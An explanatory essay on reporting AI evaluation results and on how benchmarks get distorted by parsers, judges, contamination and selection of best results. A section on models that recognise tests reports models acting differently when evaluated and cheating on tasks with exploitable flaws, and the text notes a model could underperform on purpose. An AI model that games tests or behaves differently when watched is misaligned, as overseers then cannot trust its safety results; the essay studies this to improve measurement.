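# How to report AI evaluation results, and how public benchmarks change what they measure

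## How a model's behaviour becomes a reported figure

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, records what it does, and turns the record into figures. Researchers use these figures to follow progress, companies use them to decide whether a system is ready to deploy, and regulators use them to look for risks. The usual tool is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run on many models. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an *item*. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s and describes the premise behind it, that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference in the results must come from the systems.

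The *evaluator* designs, runs and reports the test, and the *developer* trains the model; sometimes one company does both. The *construct* is the ability or tendency that the evaluator wants to measure, such as arithmetic or honesty. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the evaluator needs an *instrument*, which consists of the test items and all the prompts, settings, tools and software that turn the model's behaviour into a *score*. A score is the number for one item or for the whole benchmark. Even when the items stay the same, changing other parts of the instrument can move a score by tens of points.

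### One item, from prompt to table

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects. In one invented item, the user asks which planet in the solar system is the largest, and the model answers Jupiter. The evaluator's script then has the user insist that it is Saturn, and the evaluator scores the model's next message. The evaluator has to choose what goes in the *prompt*, meaning all the text that the model receives, including how firmly the user objects, whether the user claims to be an astronomer, and whether standing instructions come before the conversation. If the model gets the planet wrong the first time, there is no correct answer to keep, so the evaluator has to drop the item, count it as a failure, or write a correct first answer into the conversation for the model.

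The model then answers under settings that the evaluator picks: how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how long the model may reason, which tools it has, and how long its output may be. The limit on output length alone can change the score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school maths problems, changing only that limit. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Nobody would publish the 0.08%, so a limit such as 256 tokens is more worrying. The model scored 51.55% there, which is believable for a mediocre model, even though 59.2% of its answers were cut off. The software that runs the model also affects the score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which five such programs, given the same model and prompts, produced scores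 on the same benchmark that spanned 16.6 points.

Next a *parser*, usually a short program, pulls the answer out of the text. If the model wrote that Saturn is huge but the largest planet is Jupiter, a parser that takes the first planet named records Saturn, and one that takes the last records Jupiter. Verma ran three parsers on the same saved outputs from the maths problems. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule gave 54.59%. The choice of parser also affects comparisons between models, because some models format their answers more neatly than others. In a small test in *AuditKIT* (2026), three models labelled the sentiment of 100 short texts. The lowest-scoring model became competitive once a parser picked out its labels, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

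Evaluators need a rule for answers that the parser cannot read. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the ground that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out. Either rule is defensible, and the choice hardly matters when nearly every answer is readable, as in the chatbot study, which obtained valid scores for 101,977 of 102,048 answers. But in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* the parser at first failed on 97.99% of one small model's Korean answers, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. After the researchers improved the Korean parsing, the failure rate was below 15% for every model, so most of those "wrong" answers were presumably in a form that the parser did not cover. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for models that take images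 as well as text, found that changing only the rule for unreadable answers could move accuracy by up to 22 points.

A *grader* decides whether the answer is right. A program can check an answer like "Jupiter". Deciding whether a model refused a dangerous request or complied in a hedged, half-useful way takes judgement, and evaluators often give this task to an *LLM judge*, another language model with a written rubric. Judges differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, two judges whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Moving to a newer version within one family of judge models shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a benchmark's results can change even if its items don't. Judges of safety differ in more than severity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria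 and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges that agreed reasonably well with themselves but much less with each other, which suggests that different models don't share a definition of "safe". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, recommends checking any LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

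The verdict becomes the *item score*, usually 1 or 0. If the evaluator runs the item several times, the method of combining the runs changes what the score means. If the model sticks with Jupiter in two runs out of three, the mean is 0.67, a majority vote gives 1, and a rule that requires success in every run gives 0. Coding tests often use pass@k, which gives full marks for any success in k attempts. It is a poor way to test whether a model gives in to pressure, because one success would hide the other failures. Averaging the item scores gives the percentage in the published table, although an evaluator who cares about rare disasters may prefer to report the worst case. The evaluator also chooses which models appear in the table and whether to report the number of items and a margin of error with each score.

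### What the figure is about

A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%. Concluding that it has "strong reasoning ability" takes a further step, which *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, separates from ordinary statistical inference. More questions and tighter error bars support a claim about other questions of the same kind, but not the claim about reasoning. If every question was an arithmetic word problem, even a very precise score is still a score on arithmetic word problems. How well a test measures what it is meant to measure is called *construct validity*.

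*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to illustrate the gap between a score and an underlying ability. The share of mazes that a system solves depends on which mazes the evaluator included, and would change with a harder set. The largest maze that it can reliably solve is closer to a property of the system. Most published figures are percentages on a particular set of tasks, so readers have to infer the underlying ability.

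A construct may be something a model can do, which a *capability test* measures, or something it tends to do, which a *behavioural test* measures. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in similar words and calls a tendency a *propensity*. A model that answers "Jupiter" has the knowledge, but even a very knowledgeable model may tend to drop a correct answer when a user pushes back.

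More capability always helps a model pass a test, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a model a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% bet is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. In their mathematical model, success therefore rises and then falls as a tendency gets stronger, with a band of suitable levels in the middle, whereas in the standard model for capabilities it only rises. A tendency to refuse requests can also be too strong. A model that refuses every request will score 100% on refusing harmful ones, so a high score is hard to interpret as a good result unless the evaluator has also tried harmless requests.

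According to *The case for evaluating model behaviors*, an evaluator usually measures a behaviour by defining a judge for it and a range of situations, then averaging the judge's verdicts over those situations. A different mix of situations gives a different average. Models can also sometimes recognise a test. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute put three Anthropic models in simulated research jobs and found no sabotage of safety work, but when prompted, the models could reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave differently during it, which would make the figure a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. This is less of a problem for a maths test, because recognising the test doesn't make a model better at maths, though the model could do worse on purpose.

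### An invented example and its margin of error

The models and results in the example below are invented, and later sections reuse the example. An evaluator tests three models on three behaviours, with 200 items for each behaviour. Each cell shows how often the model behaved as the test intends, with the standard error in percentage points in brackets.

| Behaviour (invented data, 200 items each) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
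|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when the user objects | 92% (1.9) | 78% (2.9) | 70% (3.2) |
| Admits ignorance | 55% (3.5) | 81% (2.8) | 72% (3.2) |
| Refuses harmful requests | 80% (2.8) | 70% (3.2) | 86% (2.5) |

A *behavioural profile* gives a separate figure and uncertainty for each behaviour, without combining them. A *ranking* orders models from best to worst. To produce one from a profile, someone must first decide how much each behaviour counts. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking that someone keeps up to date.

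The percentages are reported with standard errors because the 200 items are a sample of those the evaluator could have written. Another 200 items of the same kind would have given slightly different percentages. For items scored 0 or 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of items. For a rate of 75% on 200 items, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 69% to 81%. Halving the standard error would take 800 items.

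Differences between models are less certain than they look. On refusals, C scores six points higher than A. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 3.7 points, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −1 to +13, which includes zero. Because both models took the same items, comparing them item by item, as Miller recommends, usually narrows the interval.

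The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items were 20 questions in ten wordings each, they would carry much less information than 200 separate questions. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 work at the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The standard error above is for the wider universe, which is normally what people care about. It covers only the uncertainty from sampling the items, so it does not account for errors introduced by a bad parser.

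### Developers who adapt, evaluators who adjust

The developer and the evaluator often both have a stake in the result, although the discussion so far has assumed they don't. Their stake creates two separate problems.

Once a test is public, developers can respond to it. Burden and colleagues mention that test items can end up in training data, and that repeated testing on one benchmark can make a system fit that benchmark better than the task behind it. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for raising it. Some evaluators want developers to respond. *The case for evaluating model behaviors* argues for public measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because no developer would like to top that leaderboard. This works if developers can improve the figure only by improving the behaviour, which isn't guaranteed.

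The other problem can arise without a developer's involvement. An evaluator finds a result odd and changes the parser, the judge or the rule for unreadable answers. Often the change is right, as it was with the Korean answers. But people look for bugs in results that surprise them and not in those they expected. When the choice of parser can change a score by 36 points, an evaluator could reorder models A, B and C without feeling that they had cheated. NAAIMES tells evaluators to tune prompts and settings on items that are not used for the final figures, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities.

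The two problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Keeping items private stops developers from training on them, but the evaluator can still change the parser, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Preregistration, recording the plan with a third party before results exist, constrains the evaluator. It does nothing about a model that has already trained on the items, and a detailed plan published early lets developers see what to prepare for. A company that evaluates its own model needs protection against both problems.

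## Finding out how far training has distorted a benchmark

When developers can see a test, their models' scores on it can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. This happens in several ways, some of them innocent, and each leaves different evidence. An evaluator who wants to know how distorted a benchmark has become has to check for each one separately.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, first stated what became known as Goodhart's law in 1975. Central bankers had observed stable relationships between the money supply and other parts of the economy, and hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart warned that such a relationship usually breaks down when officials try to use it to control the economy, a remark that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes. Most people know a later version: "When a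 measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997. Strathern was writing about audits of British universities.

The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong as a general rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, raising M still raises G, but by less than M rises. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. On a benchmark, a mediocre model that had memorised the answer key would have a very large discrepancy, and a few such models could mean that,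 at the top of the table, a higher score indicates a worse model.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. The model at the top of a table is probably both good and lucky. Suppose models' true success rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a 200-item test adds random error of about the same size. A model that scores 76% then has an expected true rate of about 73%, because luck accounts for half the variance in the scores. This happens even when nobody has done anything wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

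In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A coding benchmark has a similar problem if a tenth of its tests wrongly reject good programs. Up to a score of about 90%, a better programmer scores higher. Beyond that, a model can improve its score only by guessing what the faulty tests will accept.

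Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example: informative answers tend to be longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. A developer who notices that high-scoring models write long answers, and trains for length, may get higher scores from an LLM judge without helping users.

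Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, an evaluator wants to know which model programs best, but the developer wants customers and may train on the test items to get them. The model itself could also be the second party. The 2022 paper on reward models describes its own models as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warns that later ones might be able to.

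All four mechanisms concern the gap between the measure and the goal. Public measures can also change the thing being measured, an effect the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called *reactivity* in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of how American law schools responded to the yearly ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved scholarship money toward applicants with high admission-test scores. Some sent weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking didn't count at the time, and many spent heavily on brochures for the people who filled in the ranking's reputation survey. Small differences in rank also became real differences between schools, because good applicants went to the higher-ranked one. Moving applicants into part-time programmes affected only the figures, but the scholarships changed who studied law and where, so a researcher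 checking the ranking's accuracy ten years later would have been studying schools that the ranking had changed.

If buyers and researchers take "coding ability" to mean fixing bugs in Python projects that come with tests, AI developers may collect data for that task and hire people who are good at it. Their models would then really be better at fixing such bugs than at designing software from scratch.

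### How training reaches the score

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. It rarely requires bad intent, because developers train on text from the public web, where people post benchmarks, solutions and discussions of both. A model that can recite an answer was clearly trained on it, but a model can also benefit from training on items that it can't recite. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to students who see exam questions in advance and do better even if they memorise nothing. Failing to extract an item from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

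*Training on the test task* means training on material that resembles a benchmark but doesn't include its items, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. No rule forbids this, and the model may really get better at the task. It becomes a problem when evaluators compare models that have had different amounts of this training. Wang and Heckel (2026) call what a model gains from it "task familiarity" in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, and argue that readers often mistake it for capability.

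A developer can also distort a score while keeping the benchmark out of the training data. Suppose a team tries fifty training recipes, runs the same benchmark after each, and keeps the recipe with the best result. That recipe's lead is partly real and partly a fit to those particular items. Because the benchmark influenced the model only through the team's choice of recipe, a search of the training data for leaked items would find nothing. A field can do the same thing slowly if researchers keep the methods that do well on a shared test set and drop the rest.

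Money and effort also move toward whatever leaderboards count. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this as a game. Each developer splits its investment among several capabilities, such as maths and coding, and tries to maximise

average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), minus the cost of the investment,

where θᵢₖ is developer i's level in capability k, σ turns a lead over a rival into a probability of winning a comparison, and wₖ is the weight that the evaluator gives to capability k. Raising a weight makes that capability more valuable to every developer. A capability with a weight of zero earns nothing, so in this model it improves only as a by-product of something else.

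In the game, developers with similar production methods become more alike, but those that differ in what they find easy to improve can stay different. The researchers then looked at ratings for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026 from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Developers improved most where they were behind, and a gap that was 10 points larger on the site's rating scale went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The distance between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But in 29 of 104 pairings of a developer with a category, the developer had a relative strength or weakness that lasted through every quarter. Raman and colleagues say these data don't establish that leaderboards caused any of this, since competition and model development change together. If investment does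 follow the weights, the resulting scores are accurate for what the leaderboards cover, but it would be a mistake to infer from them how good the models are at things that no leaderboard covers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a result during the test itself. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, that found the same behaviour in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

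A model may wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction in a critique of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the report gives little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Readers of the safety results therefore don't know which way to correct them.

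The two attempts to measure the effect gave conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very rarely on most tasks in a set of such temptations, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw. A developer who saw only the tempting tasks would have thought that the cheating problem was nearly solved.

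Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective or a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. On this evidence, models score lower when they guess wrongly what the evaluator wants, so an evaluator can't assume that a model's recognising an evaluation always inflates its score.

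The check in both studies is easy to repeat. Evaluators can run the same items with and without a sentence announcing the test, then with a sentence stating its purpose, and report the differences. Small differences are somewhat reassuring, although the model may have already recognised the test without being told. Comparing the results with real use is better, but usually only the developer has the records.

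### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model's fix must pass all of them. Many of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on this version became a standard part of announcements of new models.

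In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which was slow by earlier standards. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the problems. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every flaw that any of them reported.

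The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem from a tool called pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the problem description did. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. A further 5.1% had other faults.

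The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and those are more likely to be faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% or so of the benchmark is faulty, and there may be more among the 362 problems it didn't cover. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

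GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that has only the description is very unlikely to guess an unstated name, so flawed tests like this one favor models that remember the published fix.

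To see how widespread this was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for every problem in the benchmark, and 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model graded how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce specifics of some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one Django problem from a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from its identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

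These examples are good evidence of exposure, but it's hard to judge its extent from them because OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, or how many points that recall added to its score. The Astropy example is weaker than the others because the fix deleted the comment that Claude quoted, so Claude could have learned it from an old copy of Astropy rather than from the benchmark. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, though, because the benchmark draws on the same public code that developers use for training. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same.

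It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same interrogation had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had produced a complete reference fix word for word. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. That estimate covers the whole benchmark, so it should be compared with the 16% minimum for Verified, not the 59.4%. SWE-bench Pro was less contaminated than Verified, but its tasks may have been no sounder.

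Other coding benchmarks have the same fault. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that finds tests that depend on names the task never states. In SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 graded tasks had such a test. Parts of the software with a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Across four other benchmarks, the fault affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, and almost none when someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone changed the scores but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

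### Giving every model the same practice

Auditing a benchmark's items does not correct for some models having had more practice at the task than others. To address this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed *train-before-test*, in which every model is trained on the same task material before the models are compared. According to Wang and Heckel, that work and a follow-up by Zhang and colleagues found that the method removed apparent gaps between newer and older models and made rankings agree better across benchmarks. If an older model catches up after brief training, the newer model's lead probably came mostly from familiarity with the task.

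Choosing the training material is difficult because an evaluator could unintentionally favour one model. Wang and Heckel trained one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on different collections of about 1,000 reasoning examples each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% across collections.

Their own version needs no separate training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training starts with a single example with a known answer, which mostly teaches the model the format. It then moves to the benchmark's own questions, without their answers. The model generates several answers to each question, and those that agree with the majority earn the reward. Varying the single starting example changed the results by less than 1%.

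To check whether practising on the test questions distorts the results, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

They then compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. When tested directly, the further-trained versions led by 27.07% on average. After every model had the same practice, the lead nearly vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its advantage. This suggests that the method doesn't just make all models look alike, and it seems able to separate some real gains from those due to familiarity.

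Whether the lead before practice was an "artifact", as Wang and Heckel put it, depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. A researcher who claims to have found a better way of teaching reasoning should compare models after equal practice. A company that will use the model as delivered cares about how it performs without practice, and for that purpose the 27% is real. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outside evaluators don't have the weights of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the results above come from much smaller models.

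### Comparing old items with new ones

For a closed model, the most informative check is to write new items. The evaluator writes them as closely as possible to the way the old ones were written, runs the same models on both sets with identical settings, and compares the scores. A drop alone is weak evidence of distortion, because the new items may be harder. But harder items should lower every model's score, so the evaluator looks for a model whose score drops much more than the others'.

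On the 200 old items testing whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects, the three invented models from earlier, A, B and C, scored 92%, 78% and 70%. Suppose they score 80%, 74% and 66% on 200 new items. B and C each lost 4 points, which is a fair guess at how much harder the new items are. A lost 12, so perhaps 8 points of its old score came from exposure to the old items. If we treat all the scores as independent, the standard error of that 8 is about 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 17. Even a distortion of 8 points is hard to tell from chance with 200 items of each kind, so an evaluator who needs a firm answer should plan to write many more items.

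Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on more than a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to lose more. The correlation was far from perfect, which fits the idea that memorised items are only one of several causes of the drop.

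This works only if the new items resemble the old ones, and most new benchmarks are designed to be harder. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new coding tasks and released only 24 to limit contamination. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. It would be wrong to attribute the gap between this score and a higher one on an older benchmark to contamination, because Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current models. If the comparison includes the models that guided the selection, they will look worse on the new items for that reason alone.

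### The ImageNet replication

The most careful comparison of old items with new ones gave a fairly reassuring result. For years, researchers developed image classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, reports results on a new test set built by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

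The order of the models, however, stayed largely the same, and each additional point on the old ImageNet test went with slightly more than one point on the new one. Later models also lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, supported this conclusion. Recht's team had matched old and new images on how often people agreed with the label, but their estimates were noisy, so they picked some images that were harder than they appeared. This is another example of regressional Goodhart, here in the evaluators' choice of images. Correcting for it reduced a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6.

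This is strong evidence that repeated tuning against one test set can do less damage than theory allows. It is much weaker evidence about contamination, because ImageNet researchers trained on a fixed set of images that was separate from the test, whereas developers of language models train on much of the public web. A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing the best of several classifiers, but someone deciding whether a model is above a safety threshold needs the score itself. On ImageNet, scores depended heavily on which images were in the test. Scores on a second set, built by the same procedure, were more than ten points lower, mostly because its images were harder. Rankings may also be more fragile now. Raman and colleagues found the leading models so close together that a distortion of a few points can reorder many of them.

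### When to retire a benchmark

A plateau in scores is a reason to read the failures. If the best models now fail mainly on items with faulty tests or ambiguous wording, further progress on the benchmark has little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Starting with the hard items, as OpenAI did, is a sensible use of expensive reviewers, but to estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark, the evaluator also needs a random sample of the remaining items.

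A more alarming sign is a model passing items that should be impossible to pass from the prompt alone, like the 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved. An evaluator could leave a few known-impossible items in the set, exclude them from the score, and watch whether models begin to solve them. Uneven drops on new items are also a sign of distortion, as is a large change in behavioural test results when a sentence tells the model it is being tested.

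A benchmark can also be retired for only some models. OpenAI's verdict on SWE-bench Verified applied to new frontier models at their current level of performance. The benchmark may still distinguish between weaker models, whose scores are far from the range where faulty tests dominate, if they haven't trained on it too. Some benchmarks are worth repairing. Ding released corrected lists of tests and additions to the task descriptions, which let an evaluator rescore old runs without rerunning the models.

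In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. If a model leads on the full set but not on the cleaner subset, readers can immediately discount its lead. SWE-bench Verified was in use for eighteen months before OpenAI withdrew its support, and a second score might have revealed the problems sooner.

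## Measuring the effect of picking the best result

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high, even if every measurement was honest and all the versions are equally good. This can happen even when the benchmark's items are sound and no developer has trained on them.

### The best of several equal variants

Picking the best result is another case of regressional Goodhart, because the version with the highest score was usually lucky. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. On average, the best score then exceeds the variants' true score by c(N) × s, where c(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

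| Variants tested (N) | c(N) | Average excess if s = 10 rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to three adds about 8 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only two or three. Quadrupling the sample size halves s, which also halves the inflation for any N.

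The table assumes independent errors, so it overstates the excess when every variant answers the same items. If those items happen to be easy, all the variants gain equally, and this shared error doesn't affect which one wins. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is c(N) × s × √(1 − ρ). In the earlier invented example, Model C refused 86% of harmful requests, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If C was the best of ten equally good versions and ρ was 0.5, its score would be about 2.7 points too high on average, which is nearly half of its six-point lead over Model A.

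Variants usually differ in quality too, as the fifty training recipes in the earlier example did, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let t be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality. Luck accounts for s²/(s² + t²) of the winner's lead over the average variant. If s and t are both 10 points, the best of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 11 of those points are real.

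The developer can remove the upward bias from picking the best result by testing the winner again on new data and reporting only the new result. Pooling the old and new data removes only part of the bias. If a model was picked based on 3,000 votes and then collected 2,000 more, its pooled score would keep about 60% of the original bias.

### The same effect without private tests

A leaderboard with many entries has this problem even if each developer submits a single model. Statisticians call it the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

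In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributed to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, using a snapshot of 173 models and 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models again on those tasks alone. They did this 5,000 times, each time comparing the winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on all 500. Their estimate is the average difference, scaled down because the full benchmark has more tasks.

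Two models shared first place with 79.2%, a score that picking the best result had inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues reranked the models, each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-ranked model in 26%. They put 13 models in the leading tier, meaning that the data aren't enough to rank those models against each other. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

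The method's mathematical guarantee assumes groups of models with exactly equal ability, which real models don't have. But it also reduced the error in a more practical test, in which Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it.

An inflation of 0.9 points matters a lot for deciding which model ranks first but little for judging how well these models program, since OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of the tasks. Keeping the tasks private would not reduce the inflation, because it comes from having only 500 of them.

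### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

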